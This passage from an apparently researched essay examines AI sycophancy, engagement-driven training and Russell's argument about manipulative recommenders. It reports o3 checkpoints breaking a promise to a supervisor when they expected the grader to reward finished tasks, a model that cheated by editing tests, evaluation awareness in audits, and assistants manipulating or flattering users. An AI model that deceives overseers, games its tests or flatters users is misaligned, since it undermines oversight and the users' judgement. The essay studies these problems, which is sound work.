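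The gap is positive when a model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the users. For their main results, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds so that changes would still show in features that were already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved while the company was training it to be more capable and before any safety training. They used three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When neither party was the grader, the gap between them changed much less.

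They then ran the same kind of test with honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped lying when they indicated that honesty would earn the reward.

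This is strategic deception by Jones and Bergen's definition. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The researchers also examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when others trained it on programming tasks. On one feature of coding style, its gap in favour of the grader averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

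The evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it doesn't describe the finished o3. It also fits the three categories awkwardly. The model's behaviour misleads the supervisor, but the model is matching what it expects the grader to reward, and the grader's standards don't change. The result is relevant to flattery because such a model would flatter users when it expected the grader to reward flattery and might stop when it didn't. Good behaviour in a test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it expects a different grader, or none.

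### How close the results come to Russell's case

Of the experiments described here, the advice setting is the most similar to Russell's recommender, because the assistant first influences a user and is then rewarded by that same user. The assistant's first answer affects whether an undecided user tries something harmful. If she does, she has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more highly.

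This setting provides limited evidence. The researchers decided in advance that the harmful choice would put users in a better mood, a set-up they call unrealistic. The assistant changes one decision and the feelings that follow it, rather than someone's tastes over months. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test would also require training the model on users whose decisions it could not affect, to see whether it still left out the risks.

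The model that talked travellers out of their trips also resembles Russell's case in that it made the user easier to satisfy. It could not supply the ticket, so it weakened her wish for one. A horizon of at most two steps was enough for the model to learn this, because the user's doubts could improve her rating almost at once.

If Russell is right, training a model to plan further ahead should make manipulation worse, but the evidence for this is thin. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and found no clear increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. Their trials therefore don't support the prediction, but they don't count strongly against it either.

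All of these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with real people because of the cost and the ethical problems, such as encouraging someone's drug use. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) suggests that lessons from simulated people may carry over to real ones in language tasks. The targeting result also makes realism somewhat less important, because targeting requires only that a few real users reward harmful answers and differ from the rest in ways a model can detect.

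A model trained on ratings from anonymous paid annotators can learn only the tricks that work on most of them, such as arguing confidently or writing a program whose faults are hard to find. These ratings are therefore more likely to teach it to mislead people in general, while ratings from its own users can also teach it which people to influence.

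## Are deployed assistants trained on their users' reactions?

At least some are. OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training in 2025, and Meta has published experiments in which its assistant learned from heart reactions. Outsiders mostly don't know how much such reactions affect the training of current products. Companies can also use reactions less visibly, by testing several finished versions on the public and keeping the one people come back to most.

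### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI began releasing a new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about its flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

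OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. On 2 May it published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). There, OpenAI said it trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

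Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs get a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.70 overall and the flattering one 0.60. The honest answer still ranks first, but its lead has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. A second change that favours flattery by 0.15 would now reverse the order, which it could not have done when the lead was 0.4.

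OpenAI's explanations don't give the actual weights or identify the main signal. They also leave it unclear whether using thumbs data was new. The first describes it as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, while the second describes it as an additional signal introduced by this update. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the simpler diagnosis that the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

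OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small random group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It let those users' approval outweigh the expert testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account of what testers noticed doesn't quite match what three employees told the Times. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

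OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an extra testing phase with volunteers, and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That last change would penalise some flattery if OpenAI measured satisfaction by asking people a month later whether the advice had worked out, but it might reward flattery if OpenAI counted how often they came back.

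### Return visits and the protests

Return visits played a part in the April decision, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The tone team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people, but the company chose it.

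Users' thumbs ratings affected how OpenAI trained the model, and their return visits affected which trained model it released. The use of return visits is closer to Russell's recommender, because they reflect behaviour over several days rather than a reaction to a single answer, and they come from people the assistant has already been talking to. Selection by return visits is still a much weaker form of the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It can favour a version that happens to keep people coming back, but it can hardly produce a complicated strategy for changing them.

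HH did better on daily returns as well as on immediate preference, which also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If people liked flattery at first and tired of it later, the longer measure should have shown that. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper says how long the test ran, so people might still have tired of HH after a few more weeks. But many users disliked the full release within hours, which suggests that the testers' average reaction hid a lot of disagreement.

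Restoring the previous version did not end the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those updates included the March version the company had just restored. OpenAI kept that version partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Heath recounts in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that users complained they missed the old model, and the company quickly brought it back. Platformer reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent much of the rest of the year looking for ways to raise it again without repeating the harm. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked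 to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, and the model's remaining users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. The company said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but the Times had already reported hundreds of millions, so the true number may have been several times higher.

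The protests could mean that GPT-4o changed what these people wanted, but they fit matching equally well, since people who had always wanted a warm and agreeable companion would also object to losing one. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what these people wanted before they started using GPT-4o.

### Chatbots tuned for engagement

OpenAI describes flattery as an accident. Other developers have set out to make chatbots more engaging and published the results.

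The clearest early case is Chai, a companion app where people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on the app's own conversations. They needed no annotators because they took the labels from users' behaviour. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept chatting after it, but not if the user left or asked for a replacement. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

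The researchers report that conversations were up to 70% longer with the reward model than without it. In a separate thirty-day experiment, they compared three versions of the reward model with no reward model, each on a different group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
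| The user doesn't ask for a replacement reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 in every 1,000 new users would otherwise have come back on day 30, about 130 would have come back with the best version. The advantage grew over the month, so users showed no sign of tiring of the replies.

Chai's reward model predicted only a message or two ahead, and it did not change the chatbot itself, so the chatbot could not learn a plan for winning people back. Irvine and colleagues looked further ahead by comparing versions on user retention. Their experiment shows that a company can increase engagement by selecting replies for it, but they did not measure flattery, so it does not show what made those replies engaging.

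Meta has gone further and trained on reactions directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI assistant will put a heart on an answer. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in their second week. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight hearts had in training alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested them on the public.

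The version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its answers became more cheerful, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A version with less weight on hearts got 9.7% more of them, and its helpfulness fell by 4%.

Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The loss in helpfulness affects everyone's answers, including those of the many people who never react. A company that trains on voluntary reactions lets a small and probably unusual group of users shape how the assistant talks to everyone else.

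The most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye when users didn't want to leave, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. This is a clear case of short-horizon behaviour, since a system optimising for hearts even ten minutes ahead would have kept the conversation going. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention and trust as signals next, but warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model.

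*CharacterFlywheel*, the account of Meta's social chatbots mentioned earlier, is the fullest public description of a company improving a chatbot's engagement over many releases. The developers wanted to raise breadth (how regularly people used the chatbots) and depth (how much they used them when they did). They tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

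The training had a short horizon, rewarding only the next reply in a conversation, mainly for being the kind annotators found engaging. Meta's developers also modelled users' thumbs ratings and the chance that someone would continue chatting within ten minutes. They decided not to use these signals directly in reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. They write that this reproduced the sycophancy problem OpenAI had found. They still used the signals to help choose example answers for fine-tuning.

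Yet the process as a whole responded to longer-term effects than any single round of training did. In one release, the reward model strongly preferred the new version's answers, but depth fell by 2.9% among real users. The developers gave actual engagement priority over predicted approval, concluding that they had trained too hard against the reward model and holding back in later versions. Each release also supplied new conversations for training the next, so its users helped shape that version.

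Meta has run the kind of loop in which Russell's mechanism could operate, on products with millions of users, but this does not show that its chatbots learned to change people. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, but a positive reply can be honest, and the developers published no sycophancy score.

### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI rejects the comparison with products designed to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finish what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It had introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also said it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

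A company could ignore time spent and still favour versions that bring people back, because the two measures can change by very different amounts. In the Chai experiment, the reward model that avoided unwanted replies raised retention by 24.7% but made conversations only 3.6% longer. Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness, but people also return for flattery, and a count of visits doesn't show which reason brought them back.

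Outsiders can see the break reminders and test whether one version of an assistant flatters more than another, but they can't see how much weight each reward signal has or which measurements companies used to decide on a release. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback, but didn't say whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still counted towards the reward. The best evidence about return visits came from employees who spoke to reporters. Smaller companion services reveal even less, and Meta's developers describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika as opaque.

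The GPT-4o episode partly supports Schneier's view that flattery is a design decision, since people at OpenAI chose the weights and approved the release. But they did not fully understand what they were choosing, because they had no test for the behaviour and did not expect the reaction.

### The newest models

By late 2026, developers were testing for sycophancy and publishing some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a small increase in "wet blanket" responses, meaning replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, so some of the improvement may have come from a general shift towards disapproval.

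Results like these compare models under test conditions and don't measure how often they flatter people in ordinary use. Capable models can also often tell when someone is testing them. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the public version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated behaviour audits, a judge found signs inside the model that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a critic on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

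In September 2026, OpenAI expanded the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The o3 results described earlier are a reason to apply the same caution to sycophancy scores.

Better scores also don't show whose reactions a company trains on or what time horizon it optimizes over. A developer could train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and suppress flattery with a second signal, or ignore users' reactions and still produce a flattering model because of its fine-tuning data.

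### Memory, advertising and personal agents

Memory across sessions lets an assistant use what it learned about someone months earlier. OpenAI said after the April episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. This fits the experiments in which a short profile of a user increased undeserved agreement. Memory doesn't by itself lengthen the horizon of training or determine who gives the rating. An assistant rewarded for one answer at a time is still rewarded that way. But memory makes a long horizon more useful to a system that already has one, because the system can track what has worked on a particular person and build on it in her next session.

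If a company sells advertisements alongside its chatbot's answers, it earns more when a user chats for an extra hour. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee brings in no more money for that hour, and the extra answers cost money to produce. Subscriptions still give the company a reason to care about the long term, because people have to keep renewing them.

Neither business model automatically changes the training objective. Advertising extends the objective's time horizon only if the company starts rewarding or selecting versions of the assistant based on future visits. Those visits provide feedback from the people the assistant influenced only if they come from people it has already served. Rewarding future visits and counting those of existing users would be natural steps for a company that depends on advertising, and recommender companies have taken both.

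Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, carry out tasks for people as well as answering their questions. A task can take many steps, so training an agent to complete one usually requires a longer horizon than training a chatbot to give one good answer. A longer horizon doesn't necessarily give the agent an incentive to influence the user. For example, if the reward depends only on whether the agent bought the right train ticket at the right price, a program can check the purchase, and flattering the user doesn't increase the reward.

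The incentive returns if the reward depends on the user's opinion of the work. She may see only the agent's report, as in the simulated booking experiment, where the assistant claimed success or talked travellers out of their trips. If a company rewards an agent for how many tasks she hands over next month, the horizon is long and the agent has been influencing the person who supplies its reward. It could then earn more reward by doing its work well, or by making her less willing to do things without it. Nobody outside OpenAI and Meta can tell which of these descriptions fits Dots or Muse without knowing what the companies reward.

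## Do agreeable assistants change the people who use them?

Researchers have run several experiments on how agreeable assistants affect real users, but most of these experiments measure changes other than the one Russell warned about.

If a woman tells an assistant about a quarrel with her sister over money and the assistant takes her side, she may come to believe that her sister owes her the money, or become more confident of something she already believed. She may also start to rely on the assistant, taking her next quarrel to it instead of to a friend. Or her preferences may change, which is what Russell's claim is about, so that she no longer wants to hear the other side of a story.

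### More certain and less sorry

Cheng and colleagues published the largest study of advice about personal conflicts in *Science* in March 2026. They first gave 11 assistants 3,027 requests for advice and measured how often the answers endorsed the user's actions or plans. People answering the same kind of request endorsed them 39% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, the assistants did so 49% more often than humans. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely".

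The figure is in percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each assistant with its difference from the human rate of 39%. The average difference on these requests was 48 points, so the assistants endorsed users' actions about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. If the figure were a ratio, the assistants' rate would be about 58%. The Korean writer Jason Lee also reads the figure as percentage points in an article on the study (Lee (2026), *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*), which puts the most agreeable model at 94%, 55 points above the human rate.

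These percentages leave out answers that took no clear side. The typical assistant gave a clear verdict on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the assistants sided with those writers 51% of the time. The assistants endorsed 47% of a third set of actions, which included deception and forging a former supervisor's signature.

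The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that took their side or disagreed with them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the agreeable group scored on seven-point scales.

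| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

For real conflicts, these differences amount to a 25% stronger sense of being right and a 10% lower willingness to make amends. The effects were larger for imagined disputes, perhaps because participants knew only what they had just read about them. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable replies.

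Neither a warm tone nor a label saying whether a human or an AI had written the reply made a difference to these judgements. People trusted the supposed AI less but were just as influenced by it. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain their influence.

The main weakness is that the experiments compare agreement only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement, and they had no group that decided without advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. The experiments don't show whether consulting an agreeable assistant leaves people more certain than consulting nobody.

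### Political opinions and false beliefs

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots in three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had short discussions about gun control with GPT-4o, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Some used the ordinary model, and others used a version instructed to validate their views.

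Across the experiments, the validating chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, Particle.news reports in *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. People who talked to them also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the standard models had no effect on attitudes. The results show what a company could do by making an assistant more flattering, but they are weaker evidence about the assistants most people use.

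In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle in which the task is to discover the rule behind a sequence of numbers. Shown 2, 4, 6, many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and test only sequences that fit the guess, so they never learn that any rising numbers would do. An assistant that supplies more fitting examples makes this mistake harder to notice. Dewey Labs' *Why does AI always agree with you* reports that 29.5% of people found the rule with an assistant whose examples were unbiased, compared with 5.9% with a sycophantic one. Ordinary ChatGPT did about as badly as the sycophantic version.

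*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot moved more of novices' wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones during a technical problem-solving task. In both experiments, people started with a mistake or made one early, and the agreeable assistant failed to correct it.

### Compared with no assistant at all

Conlon and Schwardmann included the comparison that the *Science* experiments lacked. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, what a company's shares would do, or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or an especially sycophantic one before the final decision.

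If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, it should widen the gap between people with opposite leanings. Suppose people inclined to be generous give the stranger $5 on average and people inclined to keep the money give $2. An assistant that encouraged both groups might widen the gap from $3 to $4.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. If gifts to the stranger had a standard deviation of $2, the $3 gap would shrink to about $2.56. Counting only changes that were at least marginally significant, the gap narrowed in ten of the 30 tasks and widened in one. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot were slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also became more confident in their decisions,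 whether or not the question had a correct answer.

This was not what specialists expected. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

The especially sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but it did not leave the two groups measurably further apart than people with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to people expecting some flattery and discounting it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did, which fits this explanation.

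*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also found little effect on opinions. In the study, 200 people discussed a four-day working week, bans on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Two were sycophantic to different degrees, one was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and one had no special instructions. There was no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions, although those who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the version with no special instructions. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

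The results conflict partly because people could learn more from the assistant in some tasks than in others. In the number puzzle, the sycophantic assistant only added more examples that fitted the user's guess. In an investment decision, even a flattering assistant may mention a risk the user overlooked. A quarrel is more like the puzzle, because the assistant gets only one side's account and has no independent facts to offer.

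### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

Average effects can also hide rare but serious ones. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

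Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), most of them at MIT, asked in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* whether such a spiral requires any failure of reasoning. They modelled a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts out undecided. In the model, vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. She states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says they are dangerous 60% of the time.
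2. The chatbot receives two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks at random. If it is being sycophantic, it picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

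A discouraging report multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, and an encouraging one divides them by 1.5. Two discouraging reports raise her belief from 50% to 69%. Once she has heard twelve more discouraging reports than encouraging ones, she is over 99% sure, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of sycophancy. Hardly any simulated users spiralled into false beliefs with an impartial chatbot, but half did when the chatbot was sycophantic in every reply. Sycophancy in only a tenth of replies still raised the rate. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users than a sycophantic one. The harm comes largely from a loop in which the user's stated opinion determines the evidence the chatbot presents, and that evidence makes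 the user more likely to state the same opinion again.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helps, but doesn't break the loop. When she says vaccines are dangerous, a truthful flatterer can report a discouraging fact if at least one of its two facts is discouraging, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. When she says they are safe, it reports a discouraging fact only if both are, which happens 16% of the time. If p is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next report supports her mistake is

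0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

When p is above about 71%, this exceeds one half, so a chatbot that always flatters and never lies is more likely to strengthen the mistake than to weaken it.

Warning the user also helps. In another version of the model, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how sycophantic it is during the conversation. Far fewer of these users spiral, but when between 10% and 50% of replies are sycophantic, they still spiral more often than users of an impartial chatbot. When more than half of replies are sycophantic, she notices quickly. A chatbot that selects which truths to tell misleads a warned user more than one that makes things up, because the selection is harder to detect. Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

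The model depends on strong assumptions. The user has no other source of evidence, such as a doctor, and she treats every reply as new information. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would be safer. The model shows that spirals don't require bad reasoning, but it doesn't measure how common they are. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* goes too far in calling the *Science* experiments its "empirical confirmation", since those experiments measured people after a single reply or conversation and did not test for a spiral.

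The model is also compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's results. An assistant could improve most people's decisions slightly and still lead one user in a thousand into a delusion, which would be a million people among a billion users.

### Real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looks for this loop in records of real conversations with delusional content. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the records much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This result is consistent with a loop, but a better fit is weaker evidence than an experiment. The conversations come from people who already had delusions, so they don't show how often a chatbot's agreement leads to one.

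People tend to continue conversations in which the chatbot endorses their delusions, according to the review *Characterizing the spiral*. The endorsement may keep them talking, or people deeply absorbed in a delusion may both talk for longer and draw more endorsement from the chatbot.

In a broader analysis, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for users who were handing over their judgement. Particle.news reports that the risk in any one conversation was low but adds up to many cases across all users. Users rated such conversations more favourably than others, so a company that trained an assistant on those ratings without correcting for this would reward it for taking over people's judgement.

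### Trust and the wish to return

In the *Science* experiments, participants judged the agreeable replies to be 9% to 15% better in quality and trusted their source more. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they rated themselves about 13% more likely to return. Many described the agreeable models as "objective" or "fair".

Braden Hall and William Hart found a similar attraction in an experiment with 438 people, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each participant discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. Lee (2026) recounts in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more thoughtful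 replies. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee points out that feeling you have learned something doesn't mean you will make a better decision, and that each person had only one conversation.

More flattery doesn't always make people more willing to use a chatbot again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weak. Naveed and Fain's participants liked neither sycophantic version significantly better than the ordinary one, but they rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic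 one.

These findings are consistent with each other if people like roughly the amount of agreement that current assistants provide. Making an assistant more challenging lowers its approval, and making it more flattering raises approval little or not at all. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar, and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time in their comparison with 102 other models.

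### Whether preferences change

People may always have enjoyed hearing that they are right, so neither the protests over GPT-4o nor the wish to return to an agreeable assistant is evidence that their preferences changed. The lower willingness to apologise may also reflect changed beliefs rather than changed preferences. A woman who has become convinced that she did nothing wrong will apologise to her sister less readily, even if she still wants a good relationship with her.

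Her preferences would have changed if, after months with an agreeable assistant, she found disagreement harder to bear, from friends as well as from software, or no longer cared whether her sister forgave her. None of the experiments on agreement described here followed people for weeks, so they could not have detected a slow change.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* is slightly more relevant, because its 52 participants had repeated friendly chats with an AI. For comparison, they also spent a period writing a journal. Their attitudes towards chatbots were almost identical after the two activities, at 3.37 and 3.40. This is slight evidence against the idea that friendly conversation soon makes people fonder of AI. But the chats were not necessarily sycophantic, and attitudes towards chatbots are only a small part of what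 an assistant might change.

### An effect or a learned strategy

Proof that an assistant changes its users would not show that it had learned to do so. In the experiments on agreement, researchers set how agreeable the chatbot would be, usually through written instructions. The chatbots did not learn through rewards during the experiments to make people more certain.

The vaccine model is a clearer example of the same point. Its chatbot's only aim is to support whatever the user has just said, and it would support the opposite opinion just as readily in the next round. It still drives some users to near-certainty. Repeated agreement alone can produce what looks like a campaign of persuasion. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, this chatbot has not learned to exploit its influence, because it would give the same replies to a user whose beliefs never changed.

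It is also unclear whether the change in users is what would earn the reward. In the *Science* experiments, agreeable replies made people more certain and more willing to return, but the experiments don't show that the first effect caused the second. People may simply have enjoyed the conversation, in which case the extra certainty is a side effect that earns the assistant no reward. Williams and colleagues did show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but their users were simulated.

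A system scored on return visits would favour agreement in either case, even if agreement made users only slightly more likely to return. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of coming back after each visit. She will make 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, visits on average. If a more agreeable assistant raises the chance to 92%, the average rises to 12.5, a gain of 25%. People's stated intentions to return only roughly predict whether they do, but Chai's experiment and OpenAI's test of HH both showed that companies can choose versions that bring more people back.

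If people's taste for agreement is fixed, this pressure would keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now and penalise a company that made its assistant more candid, but it would not reward ever-greater flattery. That limit would disappear if being flattered made people want more of it. Each version of an assistant would raise the level of agreement that users expect from the next, and a system scored on their visits would score higher by changing what they want, as Russell's recommender does.

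## The case that uncertainty about preferences would prevent flattery

When a system is scored on people's reactions, flattery raises its score. Russell instead wants machines to pursue what a person actually wants, without knowing exactly what that is, and to treat thumbs-ups, complaints and return visits as clues to it. An assistant built this way would gain nothing from a thumbs-up it won by flattery.

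### The assistance game

Russell argues that human objectives are in people, not in machines, so a machine that works for someone has to be uncertain about its own goal. Its evidence about that goal comes from human behaviour, which includes requests and choices but also inaction and the things people have made.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea a mathematical form, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what she does. A robot that watches a woman make coffee every morning can learn from this that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the machine always aims to get the person what she wants, and it gets better at this as it learns what that is.

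The game has two players, a human and a machine, and consists of

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of actions for each player, a_H and a_M
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible goals, θ
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), which both players share
- a prior probability for each starting state and goal
- a discount factor γ

Only the human knows θ, but both the human and the machine try to maximise the expected total of their shared reward over time, with later rewards discounted as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

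After each human action, the machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

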